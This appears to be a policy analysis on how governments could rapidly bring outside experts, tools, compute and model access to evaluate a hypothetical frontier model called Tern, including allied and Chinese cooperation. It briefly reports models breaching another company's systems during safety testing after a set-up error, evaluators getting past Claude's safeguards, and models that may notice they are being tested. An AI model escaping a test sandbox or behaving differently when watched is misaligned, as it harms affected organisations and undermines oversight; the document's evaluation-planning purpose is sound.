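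Disclosing conflicts of interest is necessary, but it is a weak safeguard. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the guesses were high exaggerated more when the guessers knew about this incentive, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. Telling ministers that an evaluator owns shares in Tern's maker could similarly leave them with a more biased assessment and little idea how to correct it.

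Officials can check company engineers' work by putting them on mixed teams. A permanent government evaluator would choose the tasks and the computing limits, and someone with no ties to the industry would repeat every successful test. Each member could record any disagreement before seeing the team's final report. These checks would take up scarce staff time, so a small core team could supervise only a few company engineers.

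Staff assigned to assess a rival company's model have no loyalty to its maker, but they have a reason to find fault. They will try hard to break the model's safeguards, and others can check any successful attack by repeating it, but they are less suited to judging how much the attack matters. In the dispute over Fable, for example, officials needed someone neutral to make the comparison with weaker models.

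With these safeguards, the work on Tern might look like this:

| Task | Tern's makers | Rival engineers | Evaluators without company ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the original tests | Yes | No | Question the makers and keep a record |
| Operate the model | Yes, under supervision | No | Choose the tasks and limits |
| Look for further abilities | Yes | Yes, behind a screen | Repeat every success |
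| Attack the safeguards | Only to suggest weak points | Yes, behind a screen | Repeat every success |
| Decide what failures mean | No | No | Yes |
| Advise ministers | No | No | Yes |

Engineers from rival companies would be the hardest to bring in legally. CAISI would have to get each a waiver or avoid most of the conflict-of-interest rules by hiring them through a contractor. If it could do neither by Friday, it could still ask the companies to run the same prompts on their own models and send back the results.

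## What tools, computing power and model access must be ready beforehand?

Even if CAISI settles every legal question by Friday morning and twenty trained outside experts arrive to test Tern, they could spend the weekend unable to work. They cannot log in if nobody has set up their accounts, and they cannot read the attack code if other people are using all the machines approved for secret work. If Tern's maker has agreed to let only two named CAISI employees use the model, the experts cannot send it any prompts.

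In the hypothetical evaluation that takes ten insiders 24 days, twenty trained newcomers would save almost 13 days if they could start immediately. If they waited three weeks for equipment and accounts, as LawAI's estimates suggest they might, they would save less than two days. The table gives rough times for a government that has prepared nothing.

| What the experts need | Time to produce it after the call |
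|---|---|
| Laptops and accounts | About 3 weeks |
| Test software | Days, if the team uses a public framework |
| Private test tasks | Months |
| Isolated test networks | Weeks or months |
| Human comparison data | Weeks or months |
| Reporting template | A day or two |
| Access to an unreleased model | Hours to weeks |
| Secure computers that can hold the weights | More than a year |

### Software and tests

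UK AISI's main testing software, Inspect, has been free for anyone to download and change since May 2024. An Inspect test starts with a dataset, which lists the tasks and usually the correct answers. A solver controls how the model attempts each task, for example by giving it a command line and letting it work until it finishes or runs out of tokens. A scorer marks the result. The model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the evaluator's machine.

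For Tern, the dataset could hold ten starting points on a mock substation network. The solver would give Tern hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, and the scorer would check whether Tern had copied a secret code from the substation's controller. An evaluator could launch 20 attempts at each starting point with one command. To test a rival model the same way, the evaluator would change little more than the model's name. Inspect records every message and command, so a newcomer could begin by reading the logs of Friday's runs.

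METR and Apollo Research have also adopted Inspect, so their staff would already know the basics. They would still have to learn CAISI's own tasks, settings and security rules. Computers on a secret network cannot fetch updates from the internet, so somebody must install the current version of Inspect and all its add-ons beforehand.

Evaluators also need private tasks, because a model may have seen the answers to published ones. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. But using a private task can expose it, because a developer can read any task sent to a model on its servers unless an agreement prevents this. A government should therefore hold some tasks back for emergencies and log which companies could have seen the rest.

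Even specialists at major AI companies can make mistakes when building a safe test network. In August 2026 Meta became the third major AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A set-up mistake had given the model internet access. Newcomers should therefore not be building networks for Tern over a weekend.

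Evaluators also need many copies of each mock network, because one attempt can spoil it for the next. Running 20 attempts at once on a 30-machine network requires 600 virtual machines and a script to restore them all afterwards.

Collecting human comparison data can cost more than testing the model. If three experts each attempt 100 tasks that take ten hours on average, at $150 an hour, the bill is

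100 × 3 × 10 × $150 = $450,000.

A team cannot do this for every new task in an emergency. It can ask several experts to estimate the times instead, and mark those figures as estimates in the report.

A reporting template is the cheapest item to prepare. For each result, it should record the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the tools and token limit, the number of attempts, every human hint, and the likely reason for each failure, so that another team can repeat the work without asking for details. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that ordered the Strategic Reserve, gave the NSA's director and other security officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. CAISI could borrow from these methods if its staff are allowed to see them.

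### What each level of access can show

Charnock and colleagues' black-box, grey-box and white-box access levels don't specify whether the safeguards are on, which matters a great deal for Tern.

| Access | What evaluators can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer could get the model to do | Whether a failure came from the safeguards or from lack of ability |
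| Private interface with high limits and visible reasoning | What long runs can achieve, and whether the model suspects a test | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What someone might achieve after getting past the safeguards | Abilities that extra training could bring out |
| Permission to train the model further | Whether a little training reveals hidden ability | Much of how the model works inside |
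| Full weights | How the model behaves when evaluators alter it, and how it does on secret tasks offline | Abilities that nobody has thought to test |

Evaluators often need access to two versions of a model at once. Suppose the public version of a model called Tern refuses all ten requests to attack a mock substation, while a version with reduced safeguards succeeds eight times out of ten. Officials would then know that Tern has the ability and that the safeguards stopped these ten requests. They would next worry about jailbreaks and theft. With only the public version, they might conclude that Tern cannot attack substations.

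Holding the weights also lets a government work without the developer watching, slowing the tests down or switching the model off.

### Internal, open-weight and foreign models

When a company keeps a model entirely to itself, outsiders may not know it exists. The company may prefer evaluators to work in its offices and on its machines. This is often quickest because nobody has to move the weights, but evaluators could not bring secret test tasks with them. For Tern, CAISI could send two people to the company on Friday while a larger team prepared to work remotely.

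Evaluators can run a model with public weights without permission if they have the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter uses one byte. A server with eight 192-gigabyte AI chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the model and its working memory. Evaluators should run the model on a sealed network, because the files that come with the weights could contain malicious code.

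Foreign models that the developer runs on its own servers are the hardest to test, and for most governments nearly every frontier model is foreign. American evaluators could open an account with a Chinese company like any other customer, but the company could block them or secretly give them a different version of the model. It could also read their prompts, so they could not safely ask about real substations. A government could still learn what the model offers the public, but not much about what it could do without safeguards.

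### What companies have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced newer agreements that let it test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House was pressing it to do so.

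These agreements are voluntary. In its announcement, NIST said that evaluators "from across government" may take part, but it did not mention outside experts. A professor with a federal faculty appointment would probably count as a government evaluator, but an engineer from METR working under a contract might not. The hiring route could decide who may access the model, so CAISI should find out whom the agreements cover before an emergency. The simplest fix would be a clause covering anyone CAISI names who has signed a standard confidentiality agreement and has no disqualifying conflict of interest.

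#### The 30-day framework

President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides a second voluntary arrangement, which gives the government 30 days of early access. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The hypothetical 24-day evaluation would fit into 30 days but not 14.

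The 30 days end at a planned release to partners, so a company that plans to keep a model internal has no date to count back from. Tern's maker plans to release it in three weeks, so even if willing, it could offer only 21 days unless it postponed the release.

Little is public about how the framework works. Officials finished it in August and showed it to companies, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details. Axios also learned that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Officials told companies they were considering adding models with public weights, Mitchell reported. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI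 models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Because of the secrecy, an outside evaluator cannot check before a surge whether its staff would meet the conditions for access. Under the order, these conditions cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider risk", the danger that someone with authorised access will leak or steal. The government could publish the few pages of conditions and keep the tests secret.

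The programme may not have started. By late August, the NSA had not said whether any company had supplied a model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean, for example, using a company's service or running a copy of the model inside a government network. Evaluators could safely use secret tasks only with a copy on the government's own network.

The best-known case, the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, came before the framework was ready. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release. It was the government's first request of this kind before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

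Some critics doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI agreed after seeing the government impose export controls on Anthropic, and that other companies will draw the same lesson. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and a Lawfare article found it unclear what law would let a president compel companies to submit models. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the limits and let courts review each decision.

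Government pressure can quickly give officials access to a model, but it does not supply working accounts or agreed rules for outsiders. It can also backfire. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute. NSPM-11 calls for contracts that stop companies from disabling AI systems the military depends on, but such a contract would not have helped the NSA because the government caused the interruption.

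The voluntary White House accord that companies signed in September does little to provide the tools, computing power or model access that experts would need. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

#### Europe and Britain

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to give it access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Its AI Office can evaluate the model to check whether it complies with the law, if the company's documents do not show this, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level, especially after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever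 is higher, for refusing access.

Article 92 deals with outsiders more clearly than any of the published American terms, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing. But the procedure is not designed to bring them in over a weekend, since the Commission must state its reasons and set a deadline, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

UK AISI relies on cooperation from AI companies. The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and the institute made a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December. The memorandums are not legally binding, and they set no terms for outside experts brought in at short notice. The institute's record of testing models before release suggests that cooperation has worked fairly well so far. It might work less well if a company expected the test results to delay a valuable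 product.

| Arrangement | Can the company refuse? | Does it cover outside experts? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| June order's 30-day framework | Yes, on paper | Unknown |
| UK AISI's agreements | Yes | No specific terms |
| Article 92 | Not without risking a fine | Yes, if they are independent |

### Computing power

Most tests of a closed model run on the developer's servers, so the government mainly needs machines for its test networks. It needs far more computing power if it wants to hold the model's weights itself. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a secure evaluation centre would need 128 to 512 top-end AI chips. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. On the assumptions above, 128 chips could run 16 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and each copy could work on many tasks at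 once.

Secure machines are in short supply. A copy of Tern's weights on a government server would be one more target for foreign spies, and the Federation of American Scientists cites a warning that no existing data centre or AI laboratory could keep out the most capable states. The Federation proposes a core facility with no connection to outside networks, and Energy Department computers for less sensitive work. Construction would begin 12 to 18 months into its plan. Until the facility is ready, CAISI would have to borrow classified machines from the national laboratories, and without a secure site it could not responsibly host a model like Tern.

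NSPM-11 gave White House officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a plan for computing power across the national security agencies. The plan should include high-security AI computing centres and a test range for national security uses. The range depends on money from Congress, and the memorandum sets no opening date for either. It also doesn't list the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, among the agencies that must help write the plan. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST, so its classified work on Tern would probably run on another agency's machines. CAISI should agree with that agency now on how many machines it could take over, and how quickly.

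### What a large evaluation costs

The cost of running AI agents through a set of tests is

tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token.

Companies charge different prices for different kinds of token. This example assumes $5 per million for new text that the model reads, $0.50 for stored text that it rereads and $25 for text that it writes, which is in the usual range for leading models in 2026. An agent rereads its own record at every step, so rereading makes up most of the total. If the shares are 3%, 96% and 1%, the average price per million tokens is

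(0.03 × $5) + (0.96 × $0.50) + (0.01 × $25) = $0.88.

At that price a 100-million-token attempt costs $88, close to the $85 for a long run on The Last Ones with a Claude model. An evaluation with 100 tasks, 10 attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt uses 50 billion tokens:

100 × 10 × 50 million × $0.88 per million = $44,000.

| Version of the evaluation | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
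| One model | 50 billion | $44,000 |
| The same model at five times the price | 50 billion | $220,000 |
| Tern and three rivals | 200 billion | $176,000 |
| One model, ten times as many tokens per attempt | 500 billion | $440,000 |

Even the most expensive version costs less than the human comparison data for the same 100 tasks. The estimate leaves out the test networks, failed set-ups and the models that mark the answers, and these could easily double it. CAISI could still afford several such evaluations a year from its $10 million, though a long series of them on expensive models would use up a small budget.

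Speed is a bigger problem than price, because developers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Processing 50 billion tokens takes about three and a half days at 10 million a minute, but almost five weeks at 1 million, regardless of how many experts are available. An agreement with a developer should therefore guarantee a minimum rate in an emergency. Officials also need authority to spend the money immediately, even on a weekend, so that tests don't stop while a finance office approves an invoice.

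### The security cost of extra people

Every person with access to Tern is another way for its secrets to get out. If each had a 0.5% chance of leaking something important during the evaluation, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 5%

with ten people and about 14% with thirty. The 0.5% is invented, and people who share a careless office would not be independent risks. The direction is still clear, and twenty newcomers on unfamiliar systems may well be more accident-prone than the ten insiders.

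CAISI can reduce the risk by giving each person only the access their task requires. If the government holds the weights, two or three permanent staff could control them. Newcomers could submit tests from locked-down terminals that let them read results but not copy files. A specialist in substation controls needs the mock network and the record of Tern's attempts, but may not need the working attack code. Almost nobody on the team needs the list of real substations that run the affected software. Accounts should expire automatically after a few weeks, and somebody outside the team should review the logs each day.

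These limits slow the work. An elicitation engineer who has to ask permission for each new tool will try fewer ideas, and the team may then underestimate Tern. Officials could give a few experienced people wide access on an isolated system and give everyone else narrower permissions. They would have to choose those people before the call and practise with them on an ordinary model, because nobody will have time on Friday morning to find out who can be trusted with what.

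## Could allied governments lend each other evaluators?

Allied governments could lend each other evaluators, but in the first days after a capability jump they would usually help more by sharing results or dividing up the tests. A visiting evaluator needs a flight, a clearance that the host accepts and a working account. The evaluator's own government will probably want them at home that week.

### Four kinds of help

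The times below are rough estimates for governments that already work together.

| Kind of help | Earliest use | What must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Hours | The company's permission, and a secure channel for secret findings |
| Splitting tests of a model with public weights | Same day | Agreed settings |
| Remote work on an unreleased model | A day or two | The company's consent, accounts and any export licence |
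| Sending people | Several days, often weeks | Accepted clearances, and rules on pay, liability and command |

Allied governments don't strictly need a treaty to lend each other evaluators. A memorandum of understanding, which usually isn't legally binding, is enough for sharing unclassified results and running joint tests. Governments normally exchange classified information only under a security agreement. They also need a binding agreement, or a change in domestic law, to settle who pays if a visiting evaluator causes damage.

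Britain has signed several memorandums that mention staff exchanges. The US Department of Commerce promised "expert personnel exchanges" in its April 2024 announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The British wording, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes, mentioned only "exploring" them. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* added secondments and shared computing power, and MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) reports that a similar agreement that May included staff exchanges. A planned exchange would not get anyone working on Tern by Saturday, but former secondees would know the other institute's tools and could help remotely.

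### What the American and British institutes have done together

In autumn 2024, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Each institute ran its own tests with its own staff, but the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how staff tried the tests on a sample of tasks, checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back, fixed them, and then ran the full set. When testing o1, they had to run the full set twice because the early version they received often failed to use its tools properly.

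To test hacking ability, the Americans used 40 public challenges. The British used 47, including 32 they had developed privately, and sorted them by the skill a person would need to solve them. The table gives each model's success rate, with the best comparison model's in brackets.

| Model | US: all 40 challenges | UK: "apprentice" level challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
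| o1 | 45% (35%) | 46% (46%) |

Claude looked slightly behind its best rival in the American tests and ahead of it in the British ones. o1 led in the American tests, helped by three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, but only tied in the British ones. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, but officials who saw only one country's results could have drawn the wrong conclusion, which is a good reason for allies to run different tests.

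Officials also need the detailed report. The o1 figure of 46% comes from the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), but their online summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36%. A minister's adviser who read only the summary would have thought o1 was well behind its rivals.

The institutes also tested biology and software skills, but UK AISI kept its biology results private both times. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes got past Claude's safeguards in most attempts.

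Both reports describe the access only as "limited", without giving a number of days. The developers saw the findings before release, but the public didn't see them until four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. The institutes' joint results on Kimi K3 in July 2026 came out within a week.

Splitting the work can save a lot of time. Suppose two institutes with ten evaluators each divide the hypothetical 24-day evaluation, which has 200 person-days of shareable work. Both do the same 20 person-days of tests, to check that their results agree, and they split the other 180. Each then has 110 person-days of work, which takes

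4 + 110/10 = 15 days.

The calculation leaves out the time the teams would spend on calls with each other, and it assumes that both get access on the same day. Still, nine days is a large saving for an arrangement that requires no travel.

### The international network and its exercises

Ten governments belong to a wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain is coordinating the network's work in 2026.

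The United States is still a member but has become less active in testing. It helped lead the pilot exercise but did not take part in the later one on AI agents. It hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and CAISI (2026) promised to keep using the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

The network has published three joint exercises, all on models that were already available. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise as of October 2026.

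| Exercise | What members tested | A main result | What they had to reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on three public tests | The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili | Different scores on the same mathematics test |
| Languages, February 2025 | Two open models, with over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, plus hacking tests | In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points | Automated marking disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers |
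| Agents, July 2025 | About 1,500 tasks in nine languages, plus hacking tests | The safer agent passed at most 57% of tasks in any language | Automated marking disagreed with people on 23 to 28% of tasks |

The pilot's mathematics test is the clearest warning for an emergency. Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9%, while Britain's scored it at 94.8% and the United States' at 96.4%, although all three used the same model and questions. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how each team's software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write. After the teams shared their code and records, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The teams were meeting weekly, but officials waiting for an assessment of Tern would not have weeks to resolve such a discrepancy.

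On a reading test, the American team spent longer improving its prompts and got a score of 82.7, almost ten points above the British team's. Both scores were accurate, but they reflected different amounts of elicitation. Allies testing Tern would therefore have to agree whether to measure its best or its typical performance.

In the agent exercise, members agreed on settings before testing. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests with the same baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then each varied different settings. Other members helped read the records, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They found that the two models had run into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of their failed tasks.

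Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely improved those models' results, but the best models of 2026 benefit from far higher limits. If allies kept using the 2025 settings, they would all underestimate Tern in the same way, and their agreement would make the wrong result look reliable. Somebody has to update the shared settings whenever models improve, and at least one institute should test with different ones.

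### What mutual-aid schemes settle in advance

Other fields have agreed rules for lending specialists. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention on assistance in nuclear emergencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency later set up its Response and Assistance Network, in which countries register teams they could send. For disease outbreaks, the World Health Organization coordinates the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, whose members include universities, laboratories and charities as well as public bodies. American states lend each other staff under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996. More than 65,000 people deployed under it after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, most of them from the National Guard.

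| | Nuclear emergencies | Disease outbreaks | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The country states what help it needs, directly or through the IAEA | The WHO circulates a list of the skills needed | A phone call, with written confirmation within 30 days |
| Cost | Free, or the requesting country repays | The WHO usually pays for travel and living costs, and employers keep paying salaries | The requesting state repays, unless the helper donates the cost |
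| Liability | The requesting country generally protects helpers from claims, but countries can opt out of this rule | Depends on the expert's contract and the host country | Helpers count as the requesting state's agents |
| Qualifications | Countries register what their teams can do | The WHO and the employer choose suitable people | Professional licences carry over, within limits the governor may set |
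| Command | The requesting country directs the work, and a team leader supervises the visitors | The WHO coordinates in support of the national authorities | The requesting state directs the work, and visitors keep their own leaders |

The state compact's request rule would suit AI best, because help can start after a phone call. But the compact applies only during an exercise or after the governor of the requesting state declares an emergency. An AI agreement should apply before anyone declares an emergency.

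The nuclear network also registers specialists who can advise from their own offices, for example by interpreting radiation measurements. Most AI evaluation could also be done remotely. An agreement between AI institutes could list which tests each member can run, how much notice it needs, and which of its people already know a partner's tools.

Qualifications would be harder to settle because evaluators, unlike nurses, have no licence that another state can recognise. Institutes could instead accept anyone who had completed a joint exercise on their software. Liability also needs more thought, because a visiting evaluator who leaked a working attack on substations could cause losses far larger than the host had expected to cover.

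### Secrets, companies and export controls

Each country issues its own security clearances, and even close allies limit what they share. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have an unusually close intelligence partnership, the Five Eyes, but six of the AI network's ten members are outside it. American officials might show a British evaluator the list of substations that run the affected software but refuse to show it to a French or Japanese one. The French and Japanese institutes could still run test attacks on a mock network that contained no real sites.

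The company's consent is a separate problem. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International network* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how risky it is to share. Evaluation standards and software such as Inspect are safe to share with everyone. Detailed elicitation methods need case-by-case decisions, because a leak could show attackers how to draw out dangerous abilities. Access to unreleased models and pre-release test results are among the most sensitive, and Thurnherr thinks it may be better to share these between two trusted allies than across the whole network.

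The reason is partly commercial. If an institute shared Tern's results with nine partners and a rival company learned the maker's secrets, Tern's maker might refuse to cooperate next time. Companies also worry about the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a network member and can use evidence against them. A developer and CAISI could specify in their agreement which foreign institutes may see results and whether those institutes may use them for enforcement.

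Even if the company agreed, an export-control order like the one in June 2026 would shut out British evaluators. The Commerce Department could write a standing exemption for named institutes before the next emergency.

Politics is also an obstacle. NIST says CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If a foreign regulator wanted evidence that might justify restricting Tern, CAISI would have a reason to withhold it.

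### When everybody needs evaluators at once

A hurricane usually leaves most states with staff they can lend, but a capability jump would alarm every government on the same day, since Tern's flaws could be in hospitals in any country. The state compact lets a member keep whatever it needs to protect itself, and under a similar rule most AI institutes would probably keep all their evaluators.

Governments would often be right to refuse to lend evaluators. If an institute with ten evaluators lends two for the length of the hypothetical evaluation, its own work takes 29 days instead of 24. The borrower saves only three days, finishing in 21, if it also has ten evaluators and the visitors know its tools. An institute with 30 evaluators would lose only about half a day by lending two, so lending is mostly practical for large teams.

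Lending makes more sense for rare specialists. Flying in one virologist who understands AI could be worthwhile if the borrower has nobody who can interpret the results. Unlike people, results and test software remain available to the lender after being shared. After UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain could help all of them this way without losing any staff.

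### A small state with few evaluators

Suppose a country has four evaluators, hosts no frontier AI company and hears about Tern on the news. Doing the whole hypothetical evaluation alone would take

4 + 200/4 = 54 days,

even if Tern's maker gave it access. If an ally shared its results, the four could concentrate on local questions, such as whether Tern can attack the country's own hospital systems or follow harmful requests in its language. With 20 person-days of such work, they would finish in 9 days.

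But the country would then depend on its ally's choice of tests and have few ways to check them. Adan and colleagues found this kind of dependence in the network's exercises. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and marked them with its own system. The public records show no model runs by Kenya in any exercise. Automated marking was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes best placed to notice mistakes in some of these languages had little control over it.

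Money does not fully explain this. Canada has no recorded model runs either, and the records don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a bigger role. Singapore is small, yet it helped lead all three exercises and had its own testing platform. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of an exercise to lead.

A small state preparing for an emergency would benefit most from securing the right to submit its own tests. Its evaluators would send a mock hospital network and prompts in their language, and an ally with access to Tern would run the tests and return the full records as well as the scores. The small state could offer local knowledge in exchange. Kenya's knowledge of local fraud, for example, would help a larger institute that had no Kiswahili speakers.

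### What a limited exchange with China could cover

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery.

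An exchange could begin with a phone line staffed day and night and a chart matching China's four levels of incident severity to those of other governments. The levels would need to be matched carefully. Zhang and colleagues note that China's current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes, so a "severe" incident might mean something different in China.

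Chinese and Western evaluators could also compare results on public tests without revealing secrets. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI recommend LAB-Bench in their risk framework. It is a set of biology questions that the American institute used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Both sides could run it on the same downloadable model and look for differences in method, as the network did in its pilot.

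Some influential people in China favour more cooperation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Chinese companies and a Beijing safety institute, calls for coordinated evaluations and joint responses to incidents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also chairs the EU's scientific panel, was one of the three people who led the work. The paper assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

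Any such exchange should exclude visiting evaluators, private tests, elicitation methods and access to unreleased models, because each could help a rival build stronger models or better attacks. Even a warning about Tern's three flaws would need careful timing. Chinese hospitals might run the same software and need the warning, but Chinese hackers could also learn from an early warning where to look. American officials could wait until the software's makers had fixes ready and then tell everyone at once.

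The two sides would also want different things. American and British evaluators can already test many leading Chinese models without permission, because the weights are public, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with Astra. Western governments lack warning before a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous new skill. Chinese rules require many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch, so Chinese officials may sometimes know in advance. Even three days' notice would let other governments prepare their test networks and call in their evaluators, though Beijing would probably ask for the same notice of American releases.
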